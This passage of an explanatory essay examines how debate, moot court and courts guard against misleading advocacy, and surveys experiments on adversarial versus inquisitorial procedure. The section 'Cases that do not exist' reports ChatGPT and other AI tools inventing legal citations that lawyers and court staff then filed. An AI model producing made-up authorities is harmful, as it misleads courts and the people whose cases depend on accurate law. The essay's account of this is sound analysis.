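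A panel of judges with different philosophies should be harder to fool, since a trick that works on a blank slate judge may fail with a stock issues judge. Eichenberg describes facing a lay judge, a blank slate judge and a traditionalist on the same panel. Debaters often pick the two they think they can win and give up on the third. Even then, a trick has to fool two judges instead of one. Publishing judges' philosophies, as the Texas state championship does, makes this targeting easier, but it also spares honest debaters from guessing what the judges want.

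### How much do judges agree?

Eichenberg reports a 1984 survey by James Hallmark, who asked debate coaches how they would vote in an imaginary round. The negative ignored the affirmative's case and made only separate arguments against the plan, which the affirmative failed to defeat. Only 62% of the coaches said they would vote negative. Eichenberg thinks all of them should have, since the negative's arguments stood. But the affirmative's case also stood, because the negative had ignored it. A policymaker would need to know the size of the benefits and harms to choose between them, and Hallmark didn't specify it. The coaches may have made different assumptions about it. The survey still shows that experienced judges can disagree widely when applying a rule that sounds mechanical.

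NCFCA (2025) tells its judges that even experienced judges may disagree about who won a close round. Rusk and Razzak, who defend debate, acknowledge bias by class, gender and race but give no figures for its size. WUDC tries to prevent one form of bias by ruling that a strong accent is not bad style. An accent can count against a speaker only if the judges, despite their best efforts, can't understand the words.

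The data on single speeches are better. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches that IBM had collected while building a debating system. People gave 152 of them, and computer programs produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from one to five for how well it opened the case, and 23 AI models then did the same.

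Some of the models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters mostly did worse, but size wasn't the only factor, since OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, also did poorly. The stronger models ranked the speeches roughly as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written text. One of the best, Qwen-72B, gave speeches by people an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did.

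That harshness disappeared when a better model wrote the speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and their five best AI judges all rated these above speeches by expert human debaters. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, because their speeches were transcripts of spoken speeches while GPT-4.1's were written as text. No people rated the new speeches, so the result may also partly reflect a preference that AI models share. The same doubt applies to the simulated rounds in which AI judges preferred the program DeepDebater to human opponents.

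Rating an opening speech is only part of a debate judge's work. Nobody replied to these speeches, so the models never had to keep a flow, spot an unanswered argument or disregard a new one at the end. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current systems, which may be better at both judging and debating.

### Moot court

Moot court judges can point out flaws in an argument themselves instead of waiting for an opponent to do it. If a student claims that police always need a warrant to search a phone, a judge can interrupt to ask about a phone that is about to receive a signal to detonate a bomb. The student has to answer, so ignoring a difficulty or rushing past it is much harder than in a debate.

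But moot court judges score the advocates instead of deciding the appeal. They usually score knowledge of the law, answers and manner, so a student can win with the side that ought to lose. This is fairer to someone who drew the weak side, but it changes the purpose of the questions. In *Judging*, a law professor's article about moot court, Kritchevsky (2006) explains that a real appeal judge asks questions to help resolve the case, while a moot judge may ask one just to see how the student copes. She quotes Alex Kozinski, the critic of moots in which students prepare both sides, who said that students respond with "glib or bombastic answers" to get a reaction from the bench.

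A student who gives a confident, witty answer to a hard question may therefore score better than one who admits that a precedent is against her and explains why she should win anyway. Kritchevsky cites an article by Henry Gabriel about an argument that won in a real court simply by pointing to the controlling precedent. Gabriel thought the same argument would have done badly in a moot because it lacked polish.

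Questioning also depends on judges who know the problem. In many law schools, older students judge the first-years, and some know little more than what they were told about their own performance a year earlier. Practising lawyers who volunteer may never have argued an appeal. Unprepared judges may hide their lack of preparation by being aggressive, and even real judges tend to question students more harshly than lawyers in court. Students who expect trick questions learn to dodge them, which is a bad habit in a courtroom where the judge wants to know the answer.

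## How do courts guard against misleading advocacy?

A judge can only ask about what she knows, and in a real case the lawyers know far more. Suppose a family sues the maker of an electric heater, claiming it overheated and burned down their house. The maker's lawyer may have seen internal tests that went badly, found an earlier ruling that favours the family, and hired an engineer who will blame the wiring. Courts have rules for each of these, so the family doesn't have to depend entirely on its own lawyer to uncover them.

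### Before the trial

American lawyers owe the court a duty of candour, which most states base on Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Minnesota's version, *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law, or offering evidence she knows to be false. If she later learns that her own witness lied about something important, she must correct the testimony, if necessary by telling the court.

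She must also disclose binding legal authority that directly contradicts her client's position if the other side has missed it. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* says this may seem counterintuitive, since the lawyer is there to win. The heater company's lawyer would have to cite the ruling that favours the family, though she could then argue that it doesn't apply. Debate judges, by contrast, let a team benefit from whatever its opponents overlook. Courts have good reason to be stricter about law, because a mistaken ruling can affect people who had no part in the case.

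A lawyer's duty to disclose unfavorable law covers only authorities she knows about, from the jurisdiction whose law binds the court, so she can keep quiet about an unhelpful decision from another state. Under an official comment on the rule, reproduced by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, she need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law". She generally has no duty to volunteer damaging facts either. According to a 2018 article in Colorado Lawyer, which gives no count, lawyers break even these limited rules "with alarming frequency", for example by citing decisions that a higher court has reversed, or by replacing the key words of a quotation with an ellipsis. Debaters lose rounds for the same kind of misquotation.

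Disclosure rules bring out some of the damaging facts before trial. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the heater company has to hand over its bad test results if the family asks for them. In a criminal case, prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that helps the defendant, even if nobody asks. These rules make it harder to hide evidence or to surprise an opponent with it, but they rely on each side to search its own files honestly.

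### What the jury may hear

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jurors see. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets her exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will prejudice, confuse or mislead them substantially outweighs its value as evidence. For example, in a trial over what caused a house fire, a photograph of the family's dead dog would help prove that there was a fire, but nobody disputes that, and the photograph might make the jurors too angry to care about the cause.

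In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) distinguish rules like this, which aim at more accurate verdicts, from rules that give up some accuracy for another purpose. A court won't normally hear what the family told their lawyer in confidence, because clients who feared exposure would stop being frank. It also won't normally hear what either side offered in settlement talks, because people would otherwise be afraid to make offers.

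Experts have their own rule because jurors may find it hard to tell sound science from a confident guess. Under Rule 702, the side that calls the engineer has to show that his opinion will help the jury, that he has enough facts, that his methods are reliable and that he applied them reliably to this fire. The judge must find each point more likely true than not before the jury hears the expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out this standard because many courts had left these questions to the jury.

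Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. The committee has spent three years on a gap in Rule 702. The rule clearly covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it may not cover AI output presented without an expert. Furman's example is a facial recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the program works. Any fault may be hidden in the program, which a lawyer can't cross-examine. The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four tests to such evidence.

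Some public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem was already affecting criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. Its new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would require the side using the result to give advance notice. It also replaces the phrase "machine-generated", which most commenters found too broad, with "artificial intelligence". In June the committee above Furman's sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

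### From cross-examination to appeal

Once the engineer has testified, the family's lawyer cross-examines him. She can ask whether he ever inspected the heater, how much the company is paying him and how often he blames the wiring. He is under oath and has to answer. Cross-examination is supposed to expose what a one-sided account leaves out, but it applies only to witnesses. The family's lawyer cannot cross-examine the company's lawyer on her closing speech and can only answer it with a speech of her own.

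The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In the heater case it falls on the family, who must show that their claim is more likely true than not. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A simple calculation shows why the two standards differ. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that the evidence makes guilt likely with probability p. The expected harm is k(1 − p) from a conviction and p from an acquittal, so a conviction does less harm only if

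p > k/(k + 1)

Courts roughly assume in civil cases that a mistaken ruling for either side is equally bad, which implies that a claim should succeed if it is more than 50% likely to be true. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio associated with the English jurist William Blackstone, the threshold for conviction rises to about 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

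A high standard of proof protects the defendant from a prosecutor who relies on insinuation, because suspicion isn't enough to convict, even if nobody rebuts it. But it makes misleading advocacy easier for the defence, whose lawyer doesn't have to prove anything and may only need to make a sound case look weak.

Judges who decide without a jury usually give reasons, often in writing, so that the loser can show a higher court where the judge went wrong. Juries normally just announce a verdict. If an appeal court finds that the trial judge wrongly admitted evidence, it still leaves the verdict alone if it thinks the mistake was harmless. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when American federal courts held about 20,000 trials and appeal courts reversed 30 verdicts because of mistakes about evidence, 16 for admitting it and 14 for excluding it.

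That is about one trial in 670, but it doesn't measure how often trial judges rule wrongly on evidence, because many mistakes never reach an appeal. Furman gives the example of a defendant who decides not to testify because the judge has ruled that the prosecutor could then bring up his old convictions. If the defendant stays silent, he can't appeal that ruling. Furman's committee found that many trial courts had been misapplying the test for admitting such convictions, with few appeals to correct them, and has recommended a stricter test.

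### Cases that do not exist

Courts can also fine lawyers who mislead them, order them to pay the other side's costs or refer them for professional discipline. Many recent cases involve citations invented by AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers had told the court that they couldn't find the cases.

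The opposing side doesn't always notice fabricated citations. In 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were made up. His opponents had missed them, so the court refused to make him pay their fees. The same year, Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling disputes in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, read a brief and found its authorities persuasive. When he looked them up to learn more, he found that some didn't exist, and he ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,000.

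Fines haven't stopped the problem. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, says courts are receiving more and more of these filings. Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders containing errors from AI tools their staff had used.

An invented case is about the easiest falsehood to catch, because anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether it exists. Checking whether a lawyer has exaggerated what a real case decided takes longer, because someone has to read the case and may disagree about what it means. An engineer's opinion that bad wiring probably started a fire is even harder to check. The growing number of sanctions for citing invented cases is therefore weak evidence of how often courts catch subtler kinds of misleading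 argument.

### Ignoring what they have heard

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge may tell them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that this doesn't reliably work. The evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling, but this depends on the explanation. According to a passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, evidence for the prosecution kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason, or said only that it had been illegally obtained. Jurors may still believe a confession even if the police obtained it illegally.

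Courts usually presume that judges can do better. Wistrich and colleagues tested this with 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Some judges read short cases containing only the admissible evidence. Others read versions that also included information they were legally required to ignore. In most of the cases, this second group first had to rule on whether the information was admissible. The table leaves out judges who ruled that they could use it.

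| What the judges had to ignore | Their decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff's confidential admission to his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
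| The complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| The plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages for an injured arm | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average drug sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| What the police found in a car | Approved the search | 24% | 28% |
| A confession taken after the police refused a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

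The settlement demands shifted the whole range of awards, not just a few extreme ones, though the medians moved less than the averages. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. The effect of the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the sentencing result comes from just 25 judges. The confidential admission provides stronger evidence. The plaintiff was suing a film studio for a producer's credit, and on the tape he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Judges who had ruled the tape privileged were still only about half as likely to find for him.

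Some of the judges may have been able to ignore the tape but chose not to, because they didn't want to reward a man they knew had no case. Wistrich and colleagues accept this possibility but point to the settlement demands. It is hard to see how justice could call for awarding less because the plaintiff had asked for too little, and more because he had asked for far too much.

In the last two cases, the judges did seem to ignore what they knew. The confession included details that only the robber would have known, yet the judges who excluded it convicted hardly more often than those who had never seen it. This may be because appeal courts are more likely to examine a conviction or a disputed search than an award of damages, or because judges habitually distrust police officers who say they smelled drugs. The experiment could easily have missed small effects, though. If seeing the material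 had shifted decisions by ten percentage points, the experiment would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the shift for the confession, and one in five for the search.

### Keeping it from them

The main advantage of excluding evidence over asking people to ignore it is that they can't react to material they never saw. In a jury trial, the judge looks at disputed evidence while the jurors are out of the room, and they decide the case without whatever she excludes. A judge who sits alone has already seen the evidence she excludes. Wistrich and colleagues therefore suggest that one judge should handle settlement talks and disputes about documents while another tries the case, although two judges would then have to learn it. They also see an advantage in flat bans over rules that weigh the value of evidence against its dangers, because a weighing test encourages lawyers to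 show the judge the evidence in the hope that she will admit it.

Excluding evidence can make a verdict less accurate. The taped admission and the robber's confession were good evidence of what had happened, so a court that never heard them would be more likely to get the facts wrong. Courts accept that risk when they enforce the rules about privilege and illegal interrogations. Whether Rules 403 and 702 improve accuracy depends on how well the judge can tell misleading evidence from useful evidence.

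Judges may not be good at screening scientific evidence. In 2000 Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked judges in Florida whether they would let a jury hear about a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to their decisions. A judge who can't spot a flaw may admit bad science or exclude good science, and the jury can't correct the second mistake because it never hears the evidence.

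Judges who admit doubtful science often rely on the opposing lawyer to expose it. A year earlier, Kovera and her colleagues had tested whether this works. They showed mock jurors a sexual harassment trial, varying the quality of the expert's research and the opposing lawyer's questions about it. Questions that brought out the weaknesses didn't make the jurors noticeably better at telling strong research from weak. In a 2015 experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera, cross-examination did help jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, so it may work when it teaches them about one specific flaw.

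Cross-examination can also damage accurate evidence. In 2003 Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne questioned five- and six-year-olds about an event they had taken part in, using leading and sceptical questions like those lawyers ask. Many children changed their answers, including correct ones. Adults are probably harder to unsettle, but lawyers have the same right to cross-examine whether the account they are defending is true or false.

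### Politics, sympathy and precedent

No rule of evidence can hide everything that might sway a judge. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether judges interpret laws to suit their politics. They gave legal problems to 253 judges and 800 members of the public, as well as to lawyers and law students. In one problem, participants had to decide whether a police officer had broken a disclosure law by alerting a family-counselling centre. Half read that the centre supported abortion rights and half that it opposed abortion, a difference that was legally irrelevant.

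The type of centre did affect the public's answers. When the centre was pro-choice, people with egalitarian and individualist values and people with hierarchical and communitarian values answered nearly alike, with 52% and 53% finding that the officer had broken the law. When it was anti-abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists found against the officer, as Kahan reports. Judges disagreed along the same lines as the public about matters such as climate change, but neither their legal answers nor the lawyers' followed that split. The law students were almost as biased as the public.

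Legal experience seems to protect people from political bias, at least on questions of law. An advocate would therefore gain little by tailoring a legal argument to the judge's politics, though an appeal to sympathy may work better.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real one from an international tribunal. They varied whether a precedent, though not a strong one, supported the lower court's ruling, and whether the defendant was described sympathetically or unsympathetically, which was irrelevant to the legal question. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than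 the description.

That is a huge gap, but with about 16 judges per defendant it amounts to roughly seven votes, so the true effect could be much smaller. The result doesn't contradict Kahan's. A brief question about a counselling centre gives a judge little reason to care about the person involved, whereas an hour with a war criminal's file may well give one.

Law students again differed from judges, but this time the students were more legalistic. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions depended on the precedent but not on how the defendant was described. Legal experience therefore doesn't necessarily make people less biased, and its effect may depend on which bias the case is likely to trigger.

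In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. It followed the precedent and paid little attention to sympathy, and rewording its instructions didn't make it decide more like the judges. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found something similar across about 50,000 decisions by people and three AI models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly, while people tended to balance the two.

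An AI judge that resists sympathy is not necessarily harder to mislead. A judge who relies heavily on precedent is more exposed to a lawyer who misstates one, and the precedent in this case was meant to be weak. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing only the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion. An advocate who gets to frame the question could exploit that. The models tested are all older than the best current ones, which may behave differently.

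### Writing the reasons

Judges might resist irrelevant material better if they had to justify their decisions. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this with judges in China, who read a case containing information designed to bias them. Those who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided immediately. In a second experiment, making judges wait and think had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra thought rather than the writing.

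The order matters because reasons written after a decision can simply defend it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges who had been swayed by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. In their reasons, Spamann and Klöhn's American judges discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character, which seems to have influenced them far more. An appeal court reading those reasons would have seen no sign of the bias.

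Judges' stated reasons can also hide legitimate influences. Chinese courts are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most Chinese judges say precedent matters little to them. But when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a case to decide in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, the judges typically read the precedents before the statutes, and the precedents seemed to influence the outcome.

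In Liu's third experiment, judges delegated the writing, much as many American judges have law clerks draft their opinions, and this reinforced the bias. A judge who decides first and leaves the explanation to a clerk still gives the appeal court something to check, but she may lose the chance to change her mind. Requiring reasons from an AI judge may do even less, since Katz and Zamir found that it hardly changed the models' decisions.

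## Does hearing two opposed advocates lead to more accurate decisions?

Most of these courtroom rules limit the damage advocates can do. Common-law courts accept the rest because they expect two opposed advocates to get closer to the truth than a neutral official would. Lawyers have argued for more than a century, mostly from experience, about whether that expectation is right. Psychologists began testing it around 1970.

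### Fuller and Frankel

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known defence of hearing opposed advocates. A judge who runs the investigation herself needs a theory of what happened to know what to ask. She forms it early, based on similar cases she has seen. After that, she pays more attention to evidence that fits the theory than to evidence that doesn't, so her first guess can become her verdict without her noticing. Fuller described the danger as a tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". If two lawyers present the case instead, she can put off forming a theory, and each lawyer has a reason to keep one explanation under consideration until she has heard both sides.

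Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, agrees that the danger is real in continental Europe. Judges there need the investigators' file to get some idea of what a witness knows before questioning them, but the file then influences what they ask. Some continental lawyers have called the judge's position "psychologically unbearable".

Frankel (1975), a federal trial judge in New York, objected in *Search for Truth* that the lawyers aren't looking for the truth. Clients pay lawyers to win, he argued, and a lawyer whose client is in the wrong often wins by keeping the truth from the court. Cross-examination doesn't solve this, because it is "equally lethal for heroes and villains". The judge can't easily make up for what the lawyers leave out either, because she comes to the trial knowing almost nothing about the case.

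Frankel wanted lawyers to disclose more of what they knew, even if that meant less confidentiality for their clients. Freedman, who defended the adversary system, replied that such reforms would radically restructure it. He described a conference of 25 prominent people, most of them lawyers and judges, who harshly criticized the system but failed to come up with an acceptable alternative.

Fuller and Frankel could both be right, because Fuller was mainly concerned with how the judge thinks and Frankel with what she gets to hear. Two opposed advocates might keep her mind open but also give her worse evidence.

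### Withholding evidence

Economists have worked out when a court can rely on people who only want to win. Suppose the heater company in the fire case has tested 100 of its heaters. Between zero and four overheated, and each number is equally likely. The company may withhold the test report but can't forge one, and the judge awards higher damages the more heaters she thinks overheated.

If the company says nothing, the judge might start by assuming the average of two failures. But a company with no failures, or only one, would rather show her its report than let her assume two. The silent companies must therefore have two, three or four failures, so her estimate rises to three. A company with two failures then also does better by producing its report. That raises her estimate for the rest to 3.5, so a company with three failures produces its report as well. Only a company with four has nothing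 to gain from doing so, and the judge can infer that a silent company had four failures.

Economists call this unravelling. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) used it to question the common view that competition between the parties brings out the facts. The judge in this example does not need a second advocate, because she knows what the company wants and knows that it has the report, so she gets everything from the company.

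The second advocate matters when the judge is less shrewd. Suppose she assumes two failures whenever nobody shows her the report, without wondering why nobody has. If the family also has a copy, the company will produce the report when it lists zero or one failure, and the family will produce it when it lists three or four. When it lists two, neither side has a reason to produce it, because her guess is already right.

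Many people need this help. When Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had people play a disclosure game in the laboratory, players with bad news often kept it to themselves, and the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough of their silence. By contrast, in the theoretical model in Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign.

Unravelling also stops if the judge can't tell whether a report exists. Suppose the family has no copy of any report, and there is an even chance that the company never tested its heaters. Out of ten such companies, five have no report, and their heaters would average two failures if tested. Three have reports showing zero, one or two failures and disclose them. The last two, with three and four failures, stay silent, and the judge can't distinguish them from the five that never ran a test. The judge's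 best estimate for a silent company is then 17 failures divided by seven companies, or about 2.4. This is far too low for the company with four failures and, on average, slightly too high for the companies with no report.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two procedures when the judge faces this kind of uncertainty. The adversarial procedure did better in his model even if the neutral arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties. This is because a judge who relies on the parties can choose which of them has to prove its case.

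Suppose a single document would settle the dispute and is equally likely to favour either side. The company has a 90% chance of finding it and the family a 30% chance, and each will produce it only if it helps their case. If neither produces it, the judge should rule against the company, which would probably have found a document in its favour. She is then wrong only when the company was right but couldn't find the document, which happens in 5% of cases. A neutral investigator with a 60% chance of finding it, the average of the two, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and will be wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases.

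The advantage in this example comes entirely from the gap between the parties. If each had a 60% chance of finding the document, the judge would also be wrong 20% of the time. An earlier draft, Shin (1996), makes the related point that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. But the judge has to know which side is better informed and draw the right conclusion when that side says nothing.

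### Who searches harder?

So far the parties have had a fixed chance of finding evidence, but they can also choose how hard to look. *Advocates*, a 1999 article by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator. Suppose the judge will award high damages if she sees evidence only for the family, nothing if she sees evidence only for the company, and a moderate sum otherwise. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides produces the same moderate award as one who did not look. If his pay depends on the award, any payment for finding evidence on both sides would also reward him for doing nothing.

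Paying a single investigator for moving the judge away from the moderate award doesn't work either. Once he has found evidence for the family, evidence for the company would cancel it and cost him his bonus, so he stops looking or hides what he finds. Two opposed advocates don't have this problem, because each gains from any evidence for his own side. The argument is weaker if a court can check how hard the investigator worked, or if he cares about doing the job properly.

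More searching doesn't guarantee a better decision, because each side shows only the evidence that helps it most. Suppose five builders price the family's repairs at $20,000, $21,000, $22,000, $23,000 and $44,000. The company presents the lowest quote and the family the highest, and a judge who splits the difference gets $32,000. A neutral official who averaged all five would get $26,000. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled the two procedures roughly this way and found that neither is always better. The parties know more about the dispute than an official does, but the official has no reason to pick extreme evidence.

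### Testing Fuller's claim

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's argument in 1972. They wrote 50 short facts about a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern. Half suggested that he had acted in lawful self-defence and half that he hadn't. College students acted as judges. The researchers first read some of them a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful violence, to make them expect guilt. Then either one person read out all 50 facts, or two people at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" read out 25 each.

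Who read the facts made no significant difference to judges with no prior expectation. Judges who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard everything from one person than when they heard two opposed advocates. The gap was widest when they had heard only the incriminating facts. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing the researchers' later book, suggest that people discount what an obvious partisan says but take a neutral speaker at face value.

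This gives Fuller some support, but Damaska points out that the experiment couldn't measure accuracy because nobody had established whether the man's violence was lawful. The judges who followed their bias may have been right. The judges also received the facts as settled, so their task was more like hearing closing speeches than weighing evidence. They only listened in both versions, whereas Fuller was worried about judges who ask the questions.

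### Testing how hard advocates search

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a similar case. They bought facts with points they believed were worth money, and each new fact cost more than the last. Some were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The others were neutral and had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

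Partisan lawyers bought more facts than neutral lawyers only when most of the facts were against their side. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 on average, compared with 20 for neutral lawyers. When three-quarters did, they bought about 18, compared with 23 for neutral lawyers, though that difference could be due to chance.

The students then chose which facts to pass on. Neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. The table shows what reached the judge from each kind of pair. For mixed pairs, the first number is the share favouring the partisan.

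| Lawyers | Facts they found | Facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

A partisan facing a neutral lawyer shifted the evidence by roughly ten percentage points in every case. Adding a partisan for the other side removed that distortion when the evidence was balanced. When the evidence was unbalanced, two partisans made the weaker side look stronger than it was, because the losing lawyer had searched for more to say. Lind and colleagues note that this helps if the early evidence was one-sided by accident. If the early evidence was representative, two partisans give the judge a less accurate picture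 than two neutral lawyers would have.

Competition also didn't give the judge more facts. Every kind of pair passed on between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them. This offers little support for the common claim that adversaries uncover everything relevant.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that working lawyers would search as the losing students did. Each student had only one case, but a busy lawyer may drop a weak case to concentrate on one she can win. Diamond and Zeisel also think the researchers' neutral procedures were sometimes "parodies" of European courts, where lawyers do oppose each other. A procedure between the two extremes might work better than either.

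### Witnesses and hidden facts

Unlike the fixed facts that the law students bought, witnesses' memories can change. Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar (1980) ran two experiments in which about 50 students each watched a film of a fight. Another student, playing a lawyer, then interviewed each witness, either as an advocate for one side or as a neutral. When the witnesses testified a week after seeing the fight, the testimony of those interviewed by an advocate leaned towards the advocate's client. This slant also affected what people who heard only the testimony thought had happened and whom they held responsible.

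The effect depended on the lawyer, and advocates who scored low on a scale of manipulativeness often got testimony that hurt their own client. If each side has its own witnesses, the two biases may partly cancel out. But if there is only one eyewitness, the side that reaches her first may change what she remembers, possibly without her or the judge realising it. Experts can also become biased towards the side they think hired them. In the study of forensic experts who wrongly believed that one side had hired them, most opposing pairs differed by more than chance could explain, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*.

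Michael Block and colleagues (2000) compared how well inquisitorial and adversarial procedures uncover a hidden fact. In their experiment, the party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew something that would discredit him. A referee decided the case under both procedures, but controlled the questioning only in the inquisitorial one. In the adversarial one, the two parties controlled it. When only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

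This fits the theory of disclosure, in which an opponent is most useful when she has some idea what the other side is hiding. Shin's theory did less well when Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. The judge in Shin's theory learns something from each party's silence, but the people in the experiment didn't reason that way, and the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Referees in the adversarial version were more likely to split the money equally. An equal split avoids a large mistake but also rewards Mr. Wrong for keeping quiet.

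In these experiments, the main danger was that an advocate would hide something. Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2008) studied experts who might lie to a jury. Competition between two experts made them more truthful, and the jurors trusted them and made better decisions. In a follow-up study, competition alone didn't raise less able participants to the level of more able ones. The gap closed when the experts faced a penalty for lying or the threat of having their statements checked. Letting them exchange reasons had a similar effect.

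### Does the opposition have to be sincere?

Businesses also appoint people to disagree, and researchers have compared several methods. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposed plan without having to suggest another. In dialectical inquiry, a second person argues for a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice with no critic. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, which is more like a debate between two advocates. A critic who doesn't need to defend a plan of her own may find it easier to concentrate on the flaws in someone else's.

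A sincere dissenter may do more good than an assigned one. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared people who really disagreed with a group with devil's advocates, whom the group knew were playing a role. Groups thought of more and better solutions with the sincere dissenters, even when they knew the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. This suggests that the problem was the role. If so, debaters and law students won't be more useful to a group because they come to believe the side they drew, as they often do.

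Nemeth's study measured ideas and didn't test whether groups reached the correct answer. Its listeners already had an opinion, and only the dissenter had an assigned role. In a debate or trial, the judge may discount both advocates equally. If Diamond and Zeisel are right about the tavern case, this discounting protected the biased judges. Such discounting may make people less curious about a dissenting view but also harder to mislead.

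American government agencies have tried both kinds of opposition. Mitchell describes structured debates that were part of the agencies' work with outside scholars on disputed technical questions. The agencies' interest in debate isn't evidence that it made their assessments more accurate.

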